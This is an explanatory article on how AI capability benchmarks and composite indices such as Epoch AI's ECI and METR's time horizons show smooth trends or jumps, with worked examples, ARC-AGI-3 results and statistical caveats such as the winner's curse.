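# Step changes and smooth trends in the benchmark record of leading AI models

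## What the benchmark record is and what would count as a jump

The benchmark record is the set of dated scores that AI models have received on standard tests. Most of these models are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers use the record to estimate how fast AI is improving and to argue about whether ability builds up steadily or arrives in leaps. The argument matters for forecasts of AI takeoff, the passage from present systems to ones that transform the economy and society. Takeoff is called continuous if progress is steady, and discontinuous if there is a sudden leap past everything that came before.

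### Scores, dates and releases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, and FrontierMath contains problems hard enough to challenge professional mathematicians. Each entry in the record lists a model, a date, a benchmark and a score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, collected the entries below.

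| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

(A dash marks a pairing with no listed score; o1-mini and GPT-5 ran at their "high" effort setting.)

GPT-4 got a nearly perfect score on GSM8K but almost zero on the contest problems, so neither test alone could have measured progress from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to full marks and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

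The date in each entry is the model's public release date, and the model may have existed inside the company for months by then. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' announcements. Because developers have a motive to publish their best numbers, Epoch AI includes results that are published whatever the outcome. This doesn't correct for developers tuning a model to a particular test, and Epoch AI accepts that such tuning makes some models look more capable than they are.

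### One number per model

A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single capability number. Epoch AI's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It works like a comparison of pupils who sat different exams. Two such pupils cannot be ranked by their marks alone, because one exam may be harder. But if enough other pupils sat both exams, their results show how much harder it is, and the two pupils can be compared. Epoch AI's *Methodology* similarly uses a statistical fit to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model gains most by doing well on the harder ones.

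The case for summarizing so many different tests in one number is that models which do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject categories. But a model that excels only in a narrow specialty can get a low ECI.

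The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon (described below).

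The ECI fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute, as the founding paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also stresses. If the scores follow a straight line over time, that trend is therefore not built into the method. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, had an ECI of 134.87 in an edition covering 147 models and 39 benchmarks, but has 140.58 in the September 2026 edition. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) changed the method itself, introducing a new way of estimating the scores and their uncertainty. An ECI score therefore means little without its edition, and subtracting a score in one edition from a score in another can create a false jump or hide a real one.

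The other long-running measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for risks, and uses a more natural unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task six times, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

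The measure describes the difficulty of the work, and a model usually needs far less time than the human did. GPT-5's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR (2026) points out that they are also all self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration.

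Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts plot them on a log scale, where each doubling takes up the same height. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that proposed the measure, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the strongest models, and METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR does not measure every release, and a missing model can make the next one on its list look like a bigger step than it was. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still missing from the list months after they came out.

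### The frontier and the reasoning models

Most arguments about jumps concern the frontier, the best score reached by any model released up to a given date. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, Claude Fable 5 raised the frontier to 162.48 in June. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed in July with 161.06 and 161.59, which left it unchanged, since the frontier cannot fall. An analyst can also study the pooled models, meaning every model with a score, whether or not it set a record.

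The scores' error margins are often wider than the steps between records, so a small step at the frontier may be mostly noise. GPT-4's ECI in the same edition is 126.19, with a 90% interval from 120.78 to 130.06. That interval includes the central estimates of the next four models to raise the frontier, a period of 15 months.

Many discussions of jumps concern a change in how developers build and run models. Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), to work through a problem at length before answering, which takes much more inference compute. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14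 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. The boundary between the two groups is somewhat blurred. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that greater inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

### Three patterns that people call jumps

If the frontier's progress speeds up from 6 points a year to 14, it has changed, but "jump" is a vague word for the change because people use it for at least three patterns, which have different consequences. The invented series below show the frontier on an index every half-year. In each, the frontier gains 2 points per half-year until a change in the fifth.

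| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| Level shift | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 114 | 116 | 118 | 120 | 122 |
| Slope change | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 111 | 116 | 121 | 126 | 131 |
| Temporary lead | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 114 | 114 | 114 | 114 | 116 |

In a level shift, one release lands 6 points above the old trend, and progress then continues at the old pace, so the frontier stays 6 points above that trend. In a slope change, the frontier starts rising by 5 points per half-year instead of the expected 2. The first such rise could be mistaken for luck, but the faster pace continues, and by the ninth half-year the frontier is 15 points above the old trend. In a temporary lead, one release lands well above the old trend, but no later model beats it until the trend catches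 up, and the series then follows the old trend again.

The slope change matters most to a forecaster because its effect keeps growing, while a temporary lead should hardly change a long-range forecast. In the fifth half-year, the level shift and the temporary lead are both at 114. In the sixth, the level shift and the slope change are both at 116, so someone who looked only at the fourth and sixth half-years could not tell them apart. The patterns can be distinguished only after later releases, so any verdict on the newest model is provisional, however large its lead.

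A one-off jump and a faster trend can also occur together. Epoch AI's 2026 report found both among reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined, with the trend two to three times faster.

### Measuring a jump in years

A newcomer can judge the size of a jump more easily in years than in index points, by asking how long progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain. The research group AI Impacts devised such a measure to look for abrupt advances in the history of technology, and describes it in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. AI Impacts divides the size of the jump by the yearly rate of progress before it to get this number of years, then subtracts the years that actually passed since the previous data point. It calls the remainder the size of the discontinuity.

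In the table's level shift, the frontier rises from 106 to 114. At the earlier rate of 4 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken two years. Only half a year has passed since the last reading, so the advance came a year and a half early. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps a catch-up after a long gap from counting as a jump. If two years had passed without a new record, the same 8 points would have been zero years early, because the earlier trend would have produced them by then.

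AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it amounts to 10 to 100 years of progress at earlier rates, and large if it amounts to 100 years or more. In its example, a measure that had been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 after a gap of five years. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years, just short of large. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher also judges that the old trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found both moderate and large discontinuities in past technologies.

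These thresholds are too coarse for AI. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, the whole climb from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 is about 36 points. Ten years of progress would be 60 points, even at the slower of Epoch AI's two rates, 6 points a year. No single release since GPT-4 can therefore have come near even a moderate discontinuity, and the record is smooth in AI Impacts' sense. But AI Impacts had in mind trends that run for decades or centuries. The AI frontier moves every few months, so an advance that comes a year or two early is worth knowing about. Measuring jumps in years of progress is still useful without the thresholds.

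The measure still has weaknesses. In the fifth half-year, it gives a year and a half for both the level shift and the temporary lead, so it does not distinguish them, and it gives only nine months for the slope change, the most consequential of the three. The result also depends heavily on which earlier rate is used. A rise of 7 ECI points is fourteen months of progress at 6 points a year but six months at 14. AI Impacts chooses the rate by judgement, using the rule of thumb that one surprising point does not establish a faster trend, but after two in a row a new trend starts at the third point.

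Such choices already lead to different readings of the actual record. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration of the ECI frontier to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, though it loosely linked the two. Epoch's 2026 report got its best fit by separating reasoning models from non-reasoning models, which ties the break to a kind of model rather than a date. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174, higher than the trend of reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted. That result could turn out to fit any of the three patterns. Does the record show jumps that belong to particular releases, or smooth trends on which each release is one more point? And how far does the answer depend on which models are counted, how benchmarks are combined,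 how time is divided, which statistical test is used, whether scores are plotted against dates or compute, and when companies choose to release their models?

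## How abrupt progress on single benchmarks adds up to a smooth index

Scores on a single benchmark often stay near zero through many releases, then climb almost to full marks within a few more. The ECI frontier, by contrast, has followed nearly straight lines. The index's formula explains much of the difference and also shows which kinds of jump a composite index would hide.

### The curve behind the index

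*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rests on one equation, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. Each benchmark has its own slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. It gives 50% when x is zero, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

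Epoch AI divides the S-shaped curve of benchmark score against capability into three parts. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores no better than guessing, which is 0% on many tests but 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Near the benchmark's difficulty, the score rises roughly in proportion to capability. Far above it, the score stays close to 100% however much the model improves.

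In a hypothetical example, the best model's capability rises by exactly one unit every half-year, and three tests all have a slope of 2 but differ in difficulty.

| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Easy test (D = 2) | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle test (D = 4) | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
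| Hard test (D = 6) | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Average of the three | 4% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 96% |

Capability rose by the same amount at every step, but the middle test alone would look like a breakthrough followed by stagnation. Its score barely changed for a year, climbed from 12% to 88% in the next year, and then levelled off. The average score gains 16 or 17 points in each of the four middle steps, because the next test starts to climb as the previous one levels off. With more tests, at evenly spaced difficulties, the nearly straight stretch would last longer.

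Real benchmarks overlap in the same way. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium effort setting scored 78% on the contest problems in OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on the research-level problems in FrontierMath. The model was close to saturating the first benchmark while most of the second one's range remained.

The ECI is not a plain average, though. Epoch AI works backwards from scores to capability, which in the simplest case means solving the equation for C:

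C = D + ln(score/(1 − score))/α

In the third half-year, the model scores 88% on the easy test. The logarithm is about 2, and dividing by the slope of 2 gives 1, so the model's capability is 3, one unit above the test's difficulty of 2. Its 12% on the middle test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty of 4, which again gives 3. The hard test adds little information. Its score of 0.2% also fits a capability of 3, but on a test with a few hundred questions that is a single right answer, which a much weaker model could get by luck.

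The paper fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty on extreme values keeps the estimates from growing without limit.

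Even then the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding five to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper sets the zero and unit by giving one benchmark, the common-sense language test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI sets them by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

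### Two ways for a curve to become steep

Scores on some benchmarks rise much faster than scores on the ones in the table. One cause is that the tasks in these benchmarks are all about equally hard, so a model that can do one of them can do nearly all of them, while a slightly weaker model can do almost none. This corresponds to a large slope, α, in the equation. With a slope of 2, a score goes from 12% to 88% over two units of capability. With a slope of 4 it takes one unit, which is half a year in the example, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes eight. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a benchmark with a steep curve registers improvements only within a narrow range of capability, and that outside this range better and worse models get about the same score.

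The other cause is all-or-nothing scoring of answers that take many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For a 20-step calculation that earns a mark only if the final answer is correct, that probability is p²⁰.

| Success rate per step | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 20 steps are right | 1% | 4% | 12% | 36% | 100% |

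The per-step rate rises by five points with each column. The first increase adds about three points to the score, and the last adds 64.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. It collected dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply past a certain size. If such abilities arrive without warning, nobody can predict what the next, larger model will be able to do.

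A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp rises came from the scoring rules. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of by whether the whole answer was right, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility, but thought it an incomplete explanation because they also saw sharp rises on classification tasks, which have no long chain of steps.

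The arithmetic is no longer in doubt, and it is a good reason to distrust any jump that appears under only one scoring rule. But not every jump is an illusion. Someone who needs the 20-step calculation done correctly can use a model that nearly always succeeds, but has little use for one that succeeds 12% of the time. Gradual scoring doesn't always remove the threshold, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text. It found that on some tasks, even under gradual scoring rules, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction had improved past a certain point. So a smooth general trend can coexist with real thresholds for particular skills, and the trend alone doesn't show where they are.

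### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and everything else

The clearest recent case of a steep rise on a single benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The non-profit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, when leading models scored under 1%, although people could solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so a model that wins with many wasted actions scores low.

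OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. This memory mattered more to Astra's score than extra thinking time did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, well above its best result on the standard one.

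The comparison that spread was 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two results come from different setups, and admits that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown Sol going from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Part of the apparent leap to 99.9% therefore comes from a change in how OpenAI ran the test.

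In the like-for-like comparison, the ARC-AGI-3 score still rose dramatically, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in about two months. GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 0.4%, so the raw gains were 7 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol and 55 points from Sol to Astra. After converting the scores with ln(score/(1 − score)), the gains are 3.05 and 2.99. If ARC-AGI-3 scores follow a logistic curve, the two steps were therefore about the same size. This calculation is rough because small differences between scores near zero change the converted gains a lot. If GPT-5.5 had scored 0.8%, for example, the first gain would be 2.35. The test also measures efficiency, so its scores may not follow a logistic curve at all.

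ARC Prize's observations of play suggest why the curve is steep. Its staff found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before launch, they had expected even a model that could finish a game to need many more actions than a person. On the adapted setup, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A modest improvement in working out the rules can therefore turn a near-zero result on a game into a near-perfect one.

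On other benchmarks Astra's gains ranged from huge to negligible. The table sets the standard-setup results on ARC-AGI-3 beside scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (standard setup) | unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | hardest mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
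| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | software | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE | software | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |

The small gain on GPQA Diamond could be a ceiling effect, since Sol's score was only five points below the maximum. A ceiling effect is less likely to explain Astra's 1.4-point gain on DeepSWE, because Sol's score was in the range where that test should be sensitive to improvements in models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

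A single index that combines these results has to fall somewhere between them. In an ECI edition from soon after the release, Epoch AI put Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of four points takes about three and a half months, and Astra's four-point lead over Sol came after about two. In the 1 September edition, Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models pointed to about 165 for early September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162 to 171. The two editions aren't strictly comparable, but Astra was evidently near the trend on the general index, even though it took ARC-AGI-3 scores most of the way from bottom to top in one release.

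Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, built from subsets of the same benchmarks and scaled to match the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but weaker elsewhere. OpenAI's results suggest that Astra's advantage over Sol was larger in mathematics than in software. Astra solved most of the Tier 4 problems that Sol had failed, but gained only six points on FrontierCode and hardly anything on DeepSWE. However, leading models may soon score too high to get a mathematics index. Epoch AI calculates a separate index only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, and 97.6% is already outside that range.

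Astra's lead over Sol was even smaller on another composite, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's table lists version 4.1.1 scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. The size of a jump thus depends on which tests are combined as well as on whether they are combined.

### Does the index smooth by construction?

The ECI would show a general leap in capability even though it combines 40 tests, so its straight lines are some evidence of steady progress. Suppose that in the invented example the model released in the fourth half-year had a capability of 5 instead of 4. It would score 99.8%, 88% and 12% on the three tests, and the equation would give 5 immediately. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't tie a model to its predecessor or pull it towards a trend. In simulations, Epoch AI could also reliably detect a doubling of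 the pace within two to three months. The real index can depart from its trend too, as it did with Claude Fable 5.2.

For narrow leaps, the objection is largely right. If the model from the third half-year scored 50% instead of 0.2% on the hard test, with its other results unchanged, its plain average would rise from 33% to 50%, as if the model had come half a year early. But a least-squares fit with the three curves held fixed would raise its capability only from 3 to about 3.03. A much higher capability would make the predictions for the other two tests less accurate, so the fit leaves the new result unexplained. A full estimation can also change the difficulties, and may rate the hard test as easier. The index therefore damps an isolated breakthrough even more than averaging would.

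On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the *Rosetta Stone* paper's predictions explain on average 71% of the variation between models. Among the misses, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An abrupt advance confined to coding would first appear as misses like these. A smooth general index is therefore no reassurance to an analyst worried about one dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5% on ExploitBench questions built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

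Some important changes may barely show up in measures of capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate on its knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. A user who relies on the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly might well consider that a jump.

The index could also understate a general leap if a new model scored close to full marks on most of its tests. Such scores show that the model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty but give little indication of how far, so the penalty on extreme values holds the estimate down. New, harder benchmarks reduce this problem only slowly, because until more models do well on them, their estimated difficulty is uncertain and, according to the paper, probably too high.

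How straight the line is depends partly on the use of a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. Benchmark designers also write new tests to separate the models of the day, so the tests change as the leading models improve. The ECI is therefore good evidence that no release so far has been far better than all its predecessors across the board, but weaker evidence that two five-point gains made years apart are equal improvements in ability.

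The November 2026 Bayesian version addresses the uncertainty of the scores more than these underlying assumptions. A Bayesian fit starts from a statement of which values are plausible and produces a range of possible capabilities for each model, with probabilities attached. According to Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, this gives the index "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and allows direct comparisons between models. It is therefore better than separate error margins for estimating how likely it is that a new model is really better than the last record-holder. But if the result is a single number, readers still can't use it to distinguish a narrow leap from a general one.

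The new version has a weakness in how it treats perfect scores, which is where jumps are most likely to appear. Tim H (2026) pointed out the problem with perfect scores within days of the change, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. In the equation, a score of 100% implies infinite capability, so an analyst has to clip it to something slightly lower. On a test with a slope of 2, clipping to 99% puts the model 2.3 units above the test's difficulty, and clipping to 99.9% puts it 3.5 units above. In the invented example, that difference equals more than half a year of progress, and it most affects the strongest and newest models.

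## Tracking the best model or all models

After scoring every model, an analyst still has to decide which ones to count. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, the frontier rose by 15 points between the middle of 2025 and the middle of 2026. In the same table, the median new release gained only 10 points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

### Why the frontier is a staircase

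To build the frontier, an analyst sorts the models by release date and records the highest score so far at each release. Statisticians call this a running maximum. The frontier rises only when a new model beats the record. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, set a record of 158.55 on 5 March 2026. The 12 models released over the next seven weeks all scored lower, so the frontier stayed flat. On 23 April, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, raising the frontier by about three points in a day.

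The best score to date would rise in steps even if research advanced smoothly, because public scores change only when a company releases something. To tell whether a step reflects a jump in progress, an analyst has to compare its height with the time since the last record. GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record by 3.2 points after seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over that time was about 1.9 points, so the model was roughly a month ahead of the trend.

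More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose the best model inside any company improves by a steady 10 points a year. If companies release once a year, the best public model trails it by 5 points on average, but if they release every two months, it trails by less than 1 point. Switching to the faster schedule raises the best public score by about 4 points on average, even though research is no faster. Releases did become more frequent. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for nearly a year, while the 17 leaders that followed it up to June 2026 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

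In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI checked for this effect by drawing straight lines between consecutive records instead of flat steps. Its main finding, that progress had accelerated, still held. But the straight lines give some days a score that no public model had yet reached, and nobody can draw the line from the current record until a model sets a new one. This makes the method more useful for studying past progress than for judging the newest model.

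### Few models, and lucky ones

From GPT-4 onwards, only 18 of the roughly 230 models in the September 2026 edition set a record when they came out. The Epoch AI analysis that dated the acceleration to April 2024 kept only 17 of 149 models. With so few points, one or two unusual scores can noticeably change a trend.

Record scores are also likely to be too high. Each score is a model's true capability plus some error, and a model is more likely to set a record if its error is positive. This is called the winner's curse. If five equally capable models have scores with independent errors and a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what the index's margins imply for recent leaders, the best score will on average be 2.3 points too high. That is two months of progress at the recent pace. With ten models, the average excess is 3.1 points. Real contenders are seldom exactly equal, and they are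 scored on many of the same tests, so the true bias is probably smaller.

The bias grows as more companies compete for the lead, which makes the trend look steeper than actual progress. A constant bias would raise every record equally and leave the slope unchanged. A lucky record also makes progress in the following months look slower, because later models have to beat an inflated score. The frontier then shows a step followed by a plateau, the same pattern that a temporary lead produces.

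Whether Claude Fable 5 set a record depends on which edition of the scores is used. In the mid-2026 edition, which Epoch AI used to measure how long each model led, it scored 161.00, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29, so it never led. In the September edition, it leads by 162.48 to 161.71. Both gaps are well within the margin of error. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

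The Bayesian version of the index doesn't remove the bias. According to Epoch AI, it treats all capabilities within a wide range as equally plausible before using the scores. It therefore doesn't pull an unusually high estimate back towards those of similar models.

### The first half of 2026

The Epoch AI table lists 41 models released from January to June 2026. Their scores range from 142.4, for Google's Gemma 4 31B, to 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. The median is 149.4, and the middle half lies between 146.3 and 154.6. Over the same period, the record rose from 155.1 to 162.5. Of the 41 models, 32 scored below the record set before 2026, and the median score was slightly below that of GPT-5, the leading model in August 2025.

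Few of these models were failed attempts at a record. Some, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are small models that their developers sell as cheap and fast. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or come from companies that usually trail the leaders by some months. A line fitted through all of them shows how the average release improves but gives little information about the best model. If Claude Fable 5 had scored ten points higher, the frontier would have ended at 172.5, a very large jump, but the median of the 41 models would not have moved and their average would have risen by only a quarter of a point. A smooth trend across all models is therefore not evidence that the frontier is smooth.

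The pool of all models eventually catches up with an advance at the frontier. The table below, calculated from the September edition, follows one record, the score of 142.67 that OpenAI's o1 set in December 2024. The 90th percentile is the score that 90% of the models from a given half-year fall below.

| Models released in | Number | Median | 90th percentile | Frontier at end | Models at or above o1's score |
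|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 31 | 119.8 | 127.2 | 130.0 | 0 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 31 | 127.5 | 135.2 | 142.7 | 1 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 33 | 139.6 | 145.6 | 147.5 | 7 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 27 | 145.0 | 152.3 | 155.1 | 21 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 41 | 149.4 | 157.7 | 162.5 | 39 |

The frontier rose most in the second half of 2024, by nearly 13 points. The median rose most in the following half-year, by 12 points, when the frontier gained only 5. An analyst who had only the pooled data would have dated the surge to 2025. Google passed o1's score in March 2025, Anthropic in May, xAI and Alibaba in July, and DeepSeek in September. Mistral's best model of early 2026 still scored just below o1.

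Other developers passed GPT-5.2 Pro's December 2025 record of 155.07 in a similar way. For seven months, only OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored higher. Then, between 16 July and 13 August 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek each released their first model above that level, though Meta and DeepSeek exceeded it by only a tenth of a point. Scores across the pool can therefore rise quickly in a month when the top score does not change.

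*How far behind are open models?* measures such delays on single benchmarks. It records when the first closed model (one available only through its developer's service) reached each of a series of score thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, and how many months later the first open model followed. On several tests, DeepSeek-R1 reached thresholds in January 2025 that o1-preview had been the first to cross 4.3 months earlier. The most recent gaps are about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. The paper notes that its method is also subject to a winner's curse, since the first model to cross a threshold tends to have had some luck. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

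Pooled figures have a bias too, because the mix of models changes. Six of the 31 models from late 2024 are different sizes of one coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and the smallest scored 87. Without these six, that half-year's median would be 129.1, and the next rise would shrink from 12 points to under 11. The weakest model from early 2026 scored 142. Some of the pool's improvement may therefore come from very small models dropping out of the data. Epoch AI says it tries to cover as many models as possible but concentrates on those that might be at the frontier, so the pool is not a random sample of what companies release.

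### Between the best and the whole pool

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by tracking something between the two, such as an upper quantile like the 90th percentile in the table. A quantile fit draws a line through the scores that leaves a chosen share of models above it. For the 90th percentile, the fit penalizes a model above the line nine times as heavily as one equally far below, which leaves about a tenth of the models above. A single high score hardly affects the line, whether it comes from luck or a real breakthrough. In the table, the 90th percentile and the median both made their largest gains in early 2025, a half-year after the frontier did. The 90th percentile also depends on how many weak models are in the data. Ten more small models in early 2026 would have lowered it from 157.7 to 156.5 without any change in the best model's score.

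Averaging the top few models solves that last problem, since extra weak models can't affect the result. The five best releases of early 2026 average 159.8, and an error in any one score moves the average by only a fifth as much. But all five came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, are versions of the same release. When only each company's best model is counted, the median of the 12 companies is much lower, at about 152. Anthropic had 162.5 and OpenAI 161.7, while Google was third with 154.6, seven points behind OpenAI.

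Another option is to count only flagships. One of the data sets in Epoch AI's April report contains the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. Models are selected by name rather than by score, which greatly weakens the winner's curse and keeps disappointing flagships in the series. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 155.9 in April 2026 when the record was 158.6, would count here but does not affect the frontier. The drawbacks are that companies choose the names and that the series would omit a surprise from any other developer.

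Tracking a single company's models removes differences between companies, which can blur a pattern considerably. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark for 34 models from ten companies. The correlation was 0.72 across all the models, but above 0.87 within each company that had at least four models. The study doesn't track progress over time, but the same kind of scatter would obscure a change in one company's pace.

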